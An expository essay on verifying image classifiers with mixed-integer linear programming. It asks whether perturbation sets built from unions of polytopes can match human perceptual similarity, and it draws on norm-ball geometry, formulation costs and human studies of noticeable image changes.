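# Can perturbation sets made of polytopes capture perceptual similarity in image classification?

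## What is a perturbation set, and why must it be a union of polytopes?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "7", to a digital image. Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps, using numbers learned from labelled examples. A network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still mislabel a picture that a person could not tell apart from one it labels correctly. Researchers in neural network verification try to rule out such errors by mathematical proof. A verifier takes a classifier, an image and a set of altered versions of that image, called the perturbation set, and tries to prove that the classifier gives every image in the set the same label as the original.

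A proof like this covers only the images in the set, so anyone who relies on it would want the set to contain the images that look like the original. Exact verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, also need the set to be a union of finitely many polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. There may be no set that meets both requirements.

### Images as points

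A classifier receives an image as a vector, or list of numbers. Each greyscale digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 784 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each small colour photograph in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Each list is a point in a space with one axis per number. The valid images fill a box in that space because every number must lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function *f* that maps each point in the space to one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

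*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term only for a slightly changed copy of an image that the classifier had labelled correctly. Perturbation sets concern this narrower meaning. The paper traces the interest in small changes to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that slightly altering an image's pixel values could change the label a leading classifier gave it, even though the image typically looked the same to a person.

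Many proposed defences followed, and researchers mostly tested them by attacking them. But an attack can fail simply because it is weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. A proof of robustness avoids this problem for the perturbation set it covers.

### Norm balls, polytopes and unions

The usual perturbation set is a norm ball: all images whose pixel-wise difference from the original has a *p*-norm of at most a radius ε. For an original *x* and an altered image *x′* the *p*-norm of the difference is

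$$\|x'-x\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x'_i-x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With *p* = 1, the Lp norm adds up the sizes of the changes over all pixels. With *p* = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the limiting case and equals the largest change in any single pixel, so the L∞ ball lets each pixel change by up to ε, independently of the rest.

An image with two pixels can be drawn as a point on a plane, with the left pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the right pixel's on the vertical axis. Around the image (0.2, 0.8), a dark pixel beside a light one, the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a square in which the left pixel ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the right pixel from 0.7 to 0.9. The L1 ball of the same radius is a diamond inside that square, with its corners at the midpoints of the square's sides. The L2 ball is a disc that contains the diamond and touches the square at the same four points.

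A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The square and the diamond are polytopes, and each needs only four inequalities. The disc is not a polytope, because finitely many straight edges can approximate its round boundary but not match it exactly. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) say in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the L1 and L∞ norms are common in verification because they lead to linear constraints.

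A union of polytopes is finitely many polytopes taken together. It may be non-convex, and it may lie in separate pieces. Suppose the mirror image (0.8, 0.2) should also count as an acceptable version of the two-pixel original. Adding a second small square around that point gives a union of two polytopes. This union excludes (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey with no edge between dark and light. The convex hull of the two squares, the smallest convex set that contains both, is much larger and includes the grey image, because it contains every weighted average of their points.

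### Verification as a mixed-integer program

The requirement that a perturbation set be a union of polytopes comes from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017, published at ICLR 2019). They write *G(x)* for the region of all allowed changes to an image *x* and intersect it with the box of valid images. A solver then searches that intersection for an adversarial example, an image *x′* for which some wrong label scores higher than the true label. If the solver proves that none exists, the classifier is robust on the whole perturbation set.

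The solver handles mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which consist of linear constraints over continuous and integer variables. The classifier must therefore be piecewise linear, which is a mild requirement because convolutional layers, average and maximum pooling, and the most common activation function all qualify. The allowed region, intersected with the set of valid images, must also be a union of polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, and it can be unbounded. Valid images form a bounded box, so the polyhedra here are always bounded, which makes them polytopes.

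Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) requires the perturbation set to be a union of polytopes, though verification in general does not. A MILP can describe a set of images with the help of variables that can only be 0 or 1. Fixing each of those variables at one of its two values leaves only linear inequalities, which describe a polytope or an empty set. There are finitely many ways to fix the variables, so the whole set is a finite union of polytopes. A round set such as the L2 ball cannot be written exactly in this form. Tjeng and colleagues do handle the L2 norm when they search for the nearest adversarial example, but they need a solver that accepts a quadratic objective.

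In return, the method offers completeness. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample for every query. An incomplete verifier works with an outer approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains the intended one. Tjeng and colleagues apply the term to the classifier's outputs, where the larger set replaces the exact set of scores that the perturbed images can produce. If every point in the larger set gives the right label, the proof is valid. If some point does not, that point may be an artefact of the approximation, and the query stays open. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open, because the problem is NP-complete, as *E-Globe* (2026) notes, and running times can grow sharply on large networks.

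### One switch for a neuron, one switch for a set

The nonlinear part of most such networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: *y* = max(*z*, 0). Its graph has a kink, so no list of linear inequalities alone can describe it. Tjeng and colleagues first compute a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on the input *z* over the whole perturbation set. If *l* is at least 0, the unit is always on and *y* = *z*. If *u* is at most 0, the unit is always off and *y* = 0. Only when the range straddles zero do they add a binary variable *a*, with these constraints:

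$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Take *l* = −2 and *u* = 3. With *a* = 0, the third constraint becomes *y* ≤ 0, which together with *y* ≥ 0 forces *y* = 0, so *y* ≥ *z* requires *z* ≤ 0. The fourth constraint becomes *y* ≤ *z* + 2 and excludes nothing. With *a* = 1, the fourth constraint becomes *y* ≤ *z*, which together with *y* ≥ *z* forces *y* = *z*, while the third becomes *y* ≤ 3 and excludes nothing. The binary variable therefore selects one of the two straight pieces of the graph. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) likewise describes the graph of a ReLU as a union of two polyhedra.

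The same device selects one polytope out of a perturbation set. For the two small squares of the two-pixel example, one binary variable *b* is enough:

$$0.1+0.6b\le x_1\le 0.3+0.6b,\qquad 0.7-0.6b\le x_2\le 0.9-0.6b.$$

With *b* = 0 these inequalities give the square around the original, and with *b* = 1 the square around its mirror image. The variable has to be a whole number because *b* = 0.5 would allow the grey image back into the set. For pieces with different shapes, *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) describes a general method called the big-M formulation. Each polytope gets its own binary variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. The inequalities of the polytopes whose variable is 0 get so much slack that they exclude nothing.

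Binary variables make the search slow because each additional one can double the number of cases. Tjeng and colleagues kept their number low by computing tight bounds. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of about 121 per image needed a binary variable at an L∞ radius of 0.1, and the solver finished without branching for over 95% of the images. More ReLUs need binary variables as the perturbation set grows, so larger sets tend to take more computation to verify.

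### What Tjeng and colleagues verified

The paper's best-known result is for that MNIST network. At L∞ radius 0.1, the verifier found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the network was robust on all the rest. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any perturbation. Earlier methods had only given a lower bound of 4.11%, from a strong attack, and an upper bound of 5.82%, from the best available proofs. The verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

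The largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, was several orders of magnitude bigger than any that a complete verifier had handled before. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the classifier mislabelled 72.93% of the unaltered test images, so the result is evidence of how large a network the method can handle, and much weaker evidence about robust vision.

Later tools have changed the method more than the sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner. This program relies mainly on fast bounds computed on graphics processors and keeps the mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. The competition's file format lets a user join several boxes with "or", so it accepts a simple union of polytopes. Most research still uses a single box, according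 to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, largely because good methods exist for computing bounds over boxes and the analysis is simpler.

### Similar in which sense?

Tjeng and colleagues tested each network on the kind of change that its designers had trained it to resist. They close by writing that defining a class of changes that yields "images perceptually similar to the original" remains an important direction of research. They add that their verifier could handle new classes, such as convolutions applied to the original image (a blur, for example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood). The resulting images must still form a union of polytopes.

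"Perceptually similar" can mean at least three things, and researchers do not always say which they mean. It can mean that a person comparing the two images cannot tell them apart. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change indistinguishable, and note that this depends on how long the observer may look and how motivated they are to find a difference. It can also mean that the difference is visible but people judge the two images to look much alike. This kind of similarity is a matter of degree, so it requires a distance between images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) treats the true perceptual distance as impossible to compute efficiently, and instead uses a distance that other researchers had fitted to human judgements. Finally, it can mean that people still recognise the same object. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match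 and crops the picture to get past an automatic filter. Viewers can see the cropping but accept it because they are still watching the same match.

A set that fits one of these senses can easily fail to fit another. The images with no visible difference from a photograph of a cat are a tiny part of all the images in which a person would recognise that cat. The larger set would include heavy crops and odd lighting, which hardly anyone would call similar in appearance. The senses are also not simply nested. One short stroke can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, and a classifier that gave both pictures the same label would be wrong even though they look much alike.

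Whichever sense of similarity one picks, a perturbation set can omit similar images or include dissimilar ones. If it omits similar images, the proof is still true but doesn't cover them, and an attacker can use them. If it includes dissimilar images, the verifier may reject a good classifier because of a "counterexample" that no person would accept as a version of the original, or it may certify a classifier for ignoring a change that should alter its answer.

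Norm balls can be criticised on both counts. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) observe in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that attacks and defences typically use these norms to measure perceptual similarity. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Gilmer and colleagues give an example of each problem. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any *p*-norm. Images at exactly the same L2 distance from an original can also range from nearly indistinguishable to plainly different.

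Raising ε does not help. With the L∞ norm, a ball large enough to include a slightly shifted copy of an image can include every valid image. Suppose an image has a hard edge between pure black (0) and pure white (1), and we shift it by one pixel across that edge. Some pixel changes from 0 to 1, so the L∞ distance between the two images is 1. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image. A union of polytopes can avoid this by using one small box around the original and another around the shifted copy, but each further shift requires another box.

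## Which sets of images can a union of polytopes describe, and at what cost?

How much adding boxes or other polytopes can achieve depends on which sets finitely many polytopes can describe and how long those descriptions become.

### What mixed-integer constraints can express

Jeroslow and Lowe (1984), in *Modelling with integer variables*, worked out which sets mixed-integer linear constraints can describe. The constraints can describe a bounded set, such as any set of valid images, if and only if it is a union of finitely many polytopes. Vielma (2015), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques*, proves the general theorem, and the bounded case follows from it.

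Here, describing a set of images means giving constraints on the pixels and possibly on extra variables, some continuous and some restricted to whole numbers. An image belongs to the set exactly when some values of the extra variables, together with its pixels, satisfy all the constraints. Geometrically, the set is the projection of a higher-dimensional set onto pixel space.

As the previous section explained, fixing every 0-or-1 variable leaves either a polytope or the empty set, and the projection of a polytope is again a polytope. If whole-number variables have no upper limit, then by the general theorem the set consists of every point obtained by taking a point in a finite union of polytopes and adding any number of copies of a few fixed vectors. If the set is bounded, these vectors must all be zero, because repeatedly adding a nonzero vector eventually leads outside any bounded region.

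The converse needs a recipe that turns any finite union into constraints. Suppose the *i*-th of *k* polytopes consists of the images *x* with *A*ᵢ*x* ≤ *b*ᵢ. Each polytope gets its own copy *x*ᵢ of the pixels and its own binary variable *y*ᵢ:

$$A_i x_i\le b_i\,y_i,\qquad x=\sum_{i=1}^k x_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^k y_i=1,\qquad y_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

If *y*₃ = 1, the copy *x*₃ must lie in polytope 3. Every other copy must satisfy *A*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ 0, and for a bounded polytope only the zero vector does. The sum *x* therefore equals *x*₃, an image in polytope 3.

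Besides sets with curved boundaries, the theorem rules out sets that lack part of their boundary, since every polytope contains its whole boundary. For example, "each pixel changes by at most 0.1" can be expressed, but "each pixel changes by less than 0.1" cannot. The same restriction applies to functions that jump, such as rounding. In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) let the function take both values at the jump, which enlarges the set very slightly. Vielma's theorem also assumes rational coefficients, which doesn't matter on a computer that stores only rational numbers.

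Even these exclusions disappear for images as computers store them. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ such images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A single image is a polytope consisting of one point, so any set of stored images is a finite union of polytopes. This includes the set of all images that a given person would call similar to a given original, although that set is too large to list point by point.

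### Approximation to any accuracy

Liu and colleagues note that finitely many polytopes can approximate any compact set (one that is bounded and includes its boundary) to any required accuracy, even if its boundary is curved. For example, one can divide the space into small cubes and keep every cube that touches the set. These cubes contain the whole set, and every image in them differs from some image in the set by at most one cube's width at each pixel.

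But this approach needs far too many cubes to be practical. Cubes of width 0.1 divide each pixel's range into ten intervals, so it takes 10⁷⁸⁴ of them to fill the box of valid 784-pixel images. Even the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, away from the edges of the box, touches at least 2⁷⁸⁴ of these cubes, although it is a single polytope with 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel. Knowing that an approximation exists therefore doesn't help until one knows how many polytopes and inequalities it needs, which depends heavily on how one writes the set.

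### The cost of a round set

In two dimensions, a polygon needs few sides to approximate a circle closely. A regular polygon with *n* sides drawn around a circle of radius 1 has its corners at distance 1/cos(π/*n*) from the centre. The corners overshoot the circle by 8.2% with 8 sides and by 2.0% with 16. Each doubling of the number of sides cuts the error to about a quarter.

The flat sides of a polytope are called facets, and describing a polytope using only pixel values as variables takes at least one inequality per facet. In *On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2001) give a rough lower bound of exp(*k*/8) facets for a polytope enclosing a *k*-dimensional ball, even if the polytope may extend to twice the ball's radius. For 784 pixels, this is more than 10⁴² facets.

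A polytope needs many facets to approximate a high-dimensional ball closely because each facet cuts off very little of the surrounding sphere. Suppose a polytope must contain a ball of radius 1 and stay inside a ball of radius 2 with the same centre. Each facet must lie at least 1 from the centre, so it can cut off only the points of the outer sphere within 60 degrees of the direction it faces. On a circle, those points make up a third of the circumference, so three sides are enough. In 784 dimensions, they make up at most a fraction exp(−98) of the sphere's surface, so the polytope needs at least exp(98) facets. The L∞ ball around the same small ball needs only 1,568 facets, but only because its corners are allowed to lie 28 times the radius from the centre.

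### Short descriptions with extra variables

A polytope with many facets can still have a short description. A simple example is the L1 ball, which contains every change *d* for which |*d*₁| + … + |*d*ₙ| is at most ε. Without extra variables, describing it takes one inequality for each way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of every *d*ᵢ. There are 2ⁿ ways, and Vielma points out that each inequality defines a separate facet. For 784 pixels, this makes 2⁷⁸⁴ facets, or about 10²³⁶.

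A lifted description, which uses extra variables, avoids the list. It adds one variable *s*ᵢ for each pixel, to bound the size of that pixel's change:

$$-s_i\le d_i\le s_i\quad(i=1,\dots,n),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\le\varepsilon.$$

This description uses 2*n* + 1 inequalities, or 1,569 for 784 pixels, and defines exactly the same ball. Lifting increases the number of inequalities from four to five for two pixels, but reduces it from 1,024 to 21 for ten pixels.

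Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found a short lifted description for the L2 ball as well, though it is still an approximation. They begin with two pixels and build a polygon by folding. Taking the absolute values of the changes to the two pixels folds the plane into a quarter. Rotating that quarter by 45 degrees and folding it along the horizontal axis leaves a wedge half as wide, and rotating by 22.5 degrees and folding again halves the wedge once more. One straight cut across this wedge unfolds into all eight sides of an octagon. Each additional fold doubles the number of sides and adds only a few variables and inequalities.

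The construction extends from two pixels to many by grouping the pixels in pairs. Each pair gets a new variable that bounds the length of its combined change, and the new variables are then paired the same way until one variable bounds the length of the whole change. With 1,024 pixels this takes ten rounds. The rounds' errors multiply, so the later rounds, which have fewer pairs, use more folds.

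The size of the lifted description grows in proportion to *k* ln(2/ε), where *k* is the number of pixels and ε here is the overshoot. For 1,024 pixels and an overshoot of 0.1%, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski count 5,784 extra variables and 13,566 inequalities. An MNIST digit can be padded to this size with 240 pixels that never change. Reducing the overshoot to one in a million less than doubles the number of extra variables and inequalities. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also prove that no lifted description can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

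The rotations involve sines and cosines, most of which are irrational, so a computer has to round them. Rounding in the wrong direction could cut off part of the ball. *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone* (Kocuk, 2019) uses rational coefficients instead.

Polytopes aren't strictly necessary for the L2 ball. Tjeng and colleagues use a quadratic solver to find the smallest change in L2 norm that produces a wrong label, and the classifier is then robust on every L2 ball of smaller radius.

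### The cost of separate pieces

Norm balls are convex, so a single polytope can describe or approximate each one. Non-convex sets need binary variables, which take more computation than inequalities. A MILP solver usually starts by solving the relaxation, an easier problem without the whole-number requirement, and then restores the requirement by splitting into cases. The relaxation always includes the convex hull of the intended set, and with a poor formulation, it includes much more.

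An example from Vielma fits images well. Suppose only one pixel may change, by up to 1 in either direction. If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values, this set is a union of 784 line segments that cross at the original image. The L1 constraints above describe it if each *s*ᵢ must be 0 or 1 and the *s*ᵢ add up to exactly 1. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives the L1 ball of radius 1, which is the convex hull of the segments and so the smallest possible relaxation.

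A more obvious formulation describes the same 784 segments with one binary variable per pixel. Setting a pixel's variable to 1 keeps every other pixel fixed. But in the relaxation every variable can equal 1/784, which lets all the pixels change by 783/784 at once. The total change is then 783, whereas the convex hull allows at most 1. A solver that starts from this relaxation has far more cases to rule out.

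The formulation with one copy of the pixels for each polytope always gives the tight relaxation, provided the polytopes are described by ordinary inequalities as above. But it is large. For 1,000 polytopes and a 784-pixel image, it needs 784,000 copied pixel variables. The big-M formulation from the previous section needs no copies but can be loose. Even with extra variables, a formulation cannot always be both small and tight. Vielma cites a theorem by Rothvoß about the set of all ways to divide *n* objects into pairs. This set has a short mixed-integer description, but no description of polynomial size has the set's convex hull as its relaxation.

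Every ReLU in the classifier involves the same trade-off. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues give the example of a ReLU whose input is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, minus 1.5. When the numbers are 1 and 0, its true output is 0, but the relaxation of the usual formulation allows 0.25. The tightest formulation without extra continuous variables needs exponentially many inequalities, so Anderson and colleagues add only those that the solver's current solution violates. In their tests on MNIST networks, a few rounds of this could cut the solution time by orders of magnitude.

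The number of polytopes in a union is a poor guide to the size of its description or how much work a solver must do. If each of 784 pixels may keep its value or turn black, the set contains up to 2⁷⁸⁴ separate images, each a single-point polytope, yet 784 binary variables describe it. In general, *t* binary variables can select among as many as 2ᵗ polytopes. The description stays short because it doesn't list them, but the solver may still have to examine many of them.

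### Three rules for building sets

A useful perturbation set would probably be defined by a procedure that alters the image or by a limit on some measure of distance from it, and only rarely by a list of polytopes. We can use three rules to tell when such a set is a finite union of polytopes.

**A linear map sends a polytope to a polytope.** Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and a linear map preserves weighted averages, so the mapped set consists of all weighted averages of the mapped corners. Adding a constant shifts the result. To encode the mapped set without computing its facets, one adds the parameters of the map as variables and writes each pixel as a linear expression in them.

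Take again the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.8). Let both pixels brighten or darken together by up to 0.1, and let the left pixel gain up to 0.05 while the right one loses as much, or the reverse. The altered images are

$$x'=(0.2,\,0.8)+\alpha\,(1,1)+\beta\,(1,-1),\qquad |\alpha|\le 0.1,\quad |\beta|\le 0.05.$$

These images form a tilted rectangle with corners (0.35, 0.85), (0.25, 0.95), (0.05, 0.75) and (0.15, 0.65). The pixels' shared brightness can change more than the contrast between them, which no L∞ ball allows. The rectangle is a linearly mapped box of parameters, which Liu and colleagues call a zonotope. If an arbitrary polytope replaces the box, they call the result a star set.

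The map only has to be linear in the parameters. The original image is fixed, so its pixel values are constants, and the procedure can use them in any way. A blur with unknown weights therefore qualifies.

**A piecewise-linear map sends a polytope to a finite union of polytopes.** Such a map divides its domain into finitely many polytopes and is linear, up to a constant, on each, so the previous rule applies to each part separately. Suppose the two-pixel image brightens by an unknown amount *t* between 0 and 0.5, and any value above 1 is reduced to 1. As *t* rises to 0.2, the image moves diagonally from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 1). The right pixel then stays at 1, and the image moves horizontally to (0.7, 1). The resulting set consists of two connected line segments, while its convex hull is a triangle.

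With 784 pixels, each saturating at its own value of *t*, the line has at most 785 segments. A formulation with one binary variable per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of binary values, nearly all of which the constraints rule out. Anderson and colleagues encode whole ReLU networks this way, one unit at a time, and the rule applies equally to networks that generate images and networks that classify them.

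**Within a polytope, the points where a piecewise-linear function is at or below a threshold form a finite union of polytopes.** The function is linear on each part of its domain, so the threshold adds one linear inequality there and leaves either a polytope or nothing. The function can be a distance from the original, including one computed by a ReLU network. For example, let *g*(*x*) be the smaller of the L∞ distances from *x* to (0.2, 0.8) and to its mirror image (0.8, 0.2). The condition *g*(*x*) ≤ 0.1 gives exactly the two small squares of the previous section.

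The converse also holds. For any finite union of polytopes, the L∞ distance to the nearest point of the union is piecewise linear and equals zero exactly on the union. Choosing a union of polytopes is therefore equivalent, in principle, to choosing a piecewise-linear distance and a threshold. *Mixed-integer bilevel representability* (2018) characterises finite unions of polyhedra in a related way, using the regions where convex piecewise-linear functions stay above a threshold.

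All three rules fail for maps that produce curved sets, such as multiplying two unknown parameters or rotating a picture by an unknown angle. A union of polytopes can only approximate these sets.

### Exact, outer and inner approximations

An inner approximation lies within the intended set, while an outer approximation contains it. A verifier's answer holds for the set it was given, so the type of approximation determines which results also hold for the intended set. A proof of robustness carries over from an outer approximation, and a counterexample carries over from an inner one.

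| Set given to the verifier | If it proves robustness | If it finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The proof holds for the intended set | The counterexample is genuine |
| Outer approximation | The proof holds for the intended set | It may lie outside the intended set |
| Inner approximation | The rest of the intended set remains open | The counterexample is genuine |

Suppose the intended set is the disc of radius 0.1 around the image (0.2, 0.8), and a classifier gives the right label as long as the two pixel values add up to less than 1.18. The sum is at most about 1.14 on the disc, so the classifier is robust there. On the square of radius 0.1 around the same image, the sum reaches 1.2 at the corner (0.3, 0.9). Even a complete verifier will report a counterexample near that corner, which is a false alarm because it lies outside the disc. An octagon around the disc keeps the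 sum below 1.16, so the verifier can prove robustness.

Suppose that the classifier fails whenever the sum exceeds 1.12. The sum is at most 1.1 on the diamond, so a verifier that uses this inner approximation proves robustness. But the disc contains the image (0.27, 0.87), whose sum is 1.14, and the classifier gets it wrong.

For the L2 ball, inner and outer approximations need nearly the same number of variables and constraints. *Polyhedral Approximation of Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets via Extended Formulations* (2014) derives an optimal inner approximation from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's outer one. A cruder method is to shrink the outer polytope. If it extends at most 0.1% beyond the ball, dividing every change in it by 1.001 puts it inside.

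A complete verifier avoids false alarms caused by overestimating the network's outputs, but it cannot correct for an outer approximation in the perturbation set itself.

A user can often dismiss a false alarm by checking whether the reported image belongs to the intended set. For a ball, this takes one distance calculation, and a false alarm still shows that the classifier fails at a radius at most 0.1% larger. If the intended set is "all images that look like the original", a person can look at the reported image and reject it. Trusting a proof on an outer approximation requires knowing that the approximation contains every image in the intended set. This is much harder to check, because no one can look at all of those images.

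### Is the format the obstacle?

A finite union of polytopes can describe any set of stored images, so expressive power does not rule out a perceptual perturbation set. Even the smooth L2 ball can be approximated to within 0.1% with about 13,600 inequalities. But most sets have no short description. There are 2ᴺ different sets of 784-pixel stored images, where *N* = 256⁷⁸⁴, so a typical set takes about *N* bits to specify in any format. A set is manageable only if it has some regularity that shortens its description.

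The images that people find similar to an original probably have such regularity. People judge similarity with brains of limited size, and many of these images differ from the original by a change in lighting or position that takes only a few numbers to specify. The norm balls were easy to write down because each has a formula, but no formula is known for human judgements of similarity. Someone has to propose a set, either through a few parameters that generate the images or through a distance that sorts them, and then compare it with people's judgements.

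## Does any norm ball match the changes that people notice?

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any norm ball contains exactly the changes that people fail to notice. They also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, 27 of which measured changes with a pixel *p*-norm. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

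### One test for every norm

Sen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a typical observer notices a change to an image if and only if the *p*-norm of the change is at least some radius *r*, where *r* depends on the image but *p* is the same for all images.

An experimenter can look for this boundary without knowing *r* by increasing a change along one direction until the observer reports seeing it. The change at that point is the just-noticeable difference for that direction. If the hypothesis holds, all just-noticeable changes to the same image have the same *p*-norm, because they lie on the surface of one ball. This is easy to check for *p* = 1 or *p* = 2, but there are infinitely many other values of *p*.

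To test them all together, Sen and colleagues used changes that move *s* colour values by the same amount *a*, up or down, and leave the rest alone. The norm of such a change is

$$\|x'-x\|_p=(s\,a^p)^{1/p}=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

For any *p*, two changes with the same *s* have equal norms only if they have the same *a*. So if people notice one of them at a clearly smaller *a* than the other, every *p*-norm fails, including L∞, for which the norm is *a*. The L0 "norm" also fails, because it only counts the changed values and so implies that *a* makes no difference to whether people see a change.

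### The experiment

Sen and colleagues started with three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, from the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Each was 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values between 0 and 255. They changed each photograph in ten directions. Eight of these moved a chosen group of values by equal amounts. The group was a single value, 288 values, the 30,603 values in a central square, or all of them. Values below 128 were raised and the others lowered, so none left the valid range. The other two directions were noise patterns from standard attacks on the image classifier Inception V3.

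Participants started from the original and pressed a key to increase the change one step at a time. They could look back at the original, and they submitted the picture when it first looked different. If they still saw no difference at *a* = 128, they could give up. In four extra trials that checked their attention, the picture stayed the same for 19 steps and became very noisy at the 20th. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who responded within two steps of that change in all four trials.

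### What people noticed

On the cat image, people noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 62 when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Both changes have the same *s*, so no *p*-norm fits both medians. Colour also mattered. On the panda image, the median was 57.5 when only the red values of 288 scattered pixels changed, and 31 when all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels changed, which is also 288 values.

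The medians for four changes to the cat show that the usual norms are a poor match for what people notice. Multiplying each median by *s*^(1/*p*) gives the norm of that change at the point where people noticed it. If a norm matched what people notice, all four numbers in its column would be equal.

| Change to the cat image | L∞ (median *a*) | L1 | L2 | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 288 scattered pixels | 62 | 17,856 | 1,052 | 409 |
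| Red, 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 | 10,656 | 628 | 244 |
| All colours, central 8 × 12 rectangle | 35 | 10,080 | 594 | 231 |
| All colours, central 101 × 101 square | 12 | 367,236 | 2,099 | 375 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 5.2 | 36 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The L1 norm depends too heavily on the number of changed values, so its value for the large square is far too high. The L∞ norm doesn't depend on that number, and its value for the square is too low. The 3-norm is a compromise between them, and it also had the least spread of all the measures when Sen and colleagues pooled every participant and direction for each photograph. But no choice of *p* brings the ratio in the last row below 1.7, because that is the ratio between the dots and the eyes. The 3-norm ball also has a curved boundary, so a MILP could only approximate it.

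The mismatches get larger when all ten directions are compared. On the panda, the median L1 norm was 8,928 for scattered dots in all three colours and 1,068,581 for one kind of attack noise, about 120 times as much. On the macaw, the median L2 norm was 1,049 for attack noise and 4,402 for a change to the whole picture.

Weighting the pixels would account for the cat's eyes, because a box can allow smaller changes around the eyes than elsewhere and still be a single polytope. But no such box fits another result on the panda. People noticed a change to the central square at a median of 6, and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. A whole-picture change of 7 alters every value at least as much as a central-square change of 6, and in the same direction. Any box around the original that contains the whole-picture change must therefore contain the central-square change too, although people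 tend to notice only the latter. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white fur.

Polytopes in general don't have this problem. The tilted rectangle in the previous section allows the two pixels to change by 0.15 and 0.05, but not by the smaller amounts 0.11 and 0.

### Three other measures

Sen and colleagues also tried three alternatives to the pixel norms, and all three failed.

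Earth mover's distance, as they used it, measures how far the values in one image's histogram must move to match another's. It ignores position, so the distance between a picture and a shuffled copy of its pixels is zero. On the cat image, the distance had to be far larger for people to notice a change to the whole picture than a change to the small central rectangle, which affects only about one value in a thousand.

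The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows. On the panda image, it gave clearly different scores to attack noise and whole-picture changes, though both were just noticeable.

The last alternative was the distance between deep features, the 2,048 numbers that Inception V3 computes just before its final answer. For the macaw image, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for attack noise. This test may have been harsh, because the attack had targeted the same network and could be expected to move its features a long way. Sen and colleagues did not test distances fitted to human judgements.

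These failures are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports nine statistical tests, and the largest *p*-value is 0.00021, below the threshold of 0.0011 for significance at the 1% level after correcting for nine tests.

### Ranking attack noise

A measure may still rank altered images in roughly the right order even if it can't identify the point at which changes become visible. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human scores that can be used to test this ranking. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 altered images. Eighteen people in a laboratory with controlled lighting viewed the altered images beside the originals and rated them from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

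Fezza and colleagues compared the average ratings with L0, L2 and L∞ and with fifteen fidelity measures, which are formulas that predict how much visible damage an image has. The L∞ norm did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.645 (1 means perfect agreement on the order). None of the other measures scored below 0.9. L∞ probably did worst because it ignores how many pixels change.

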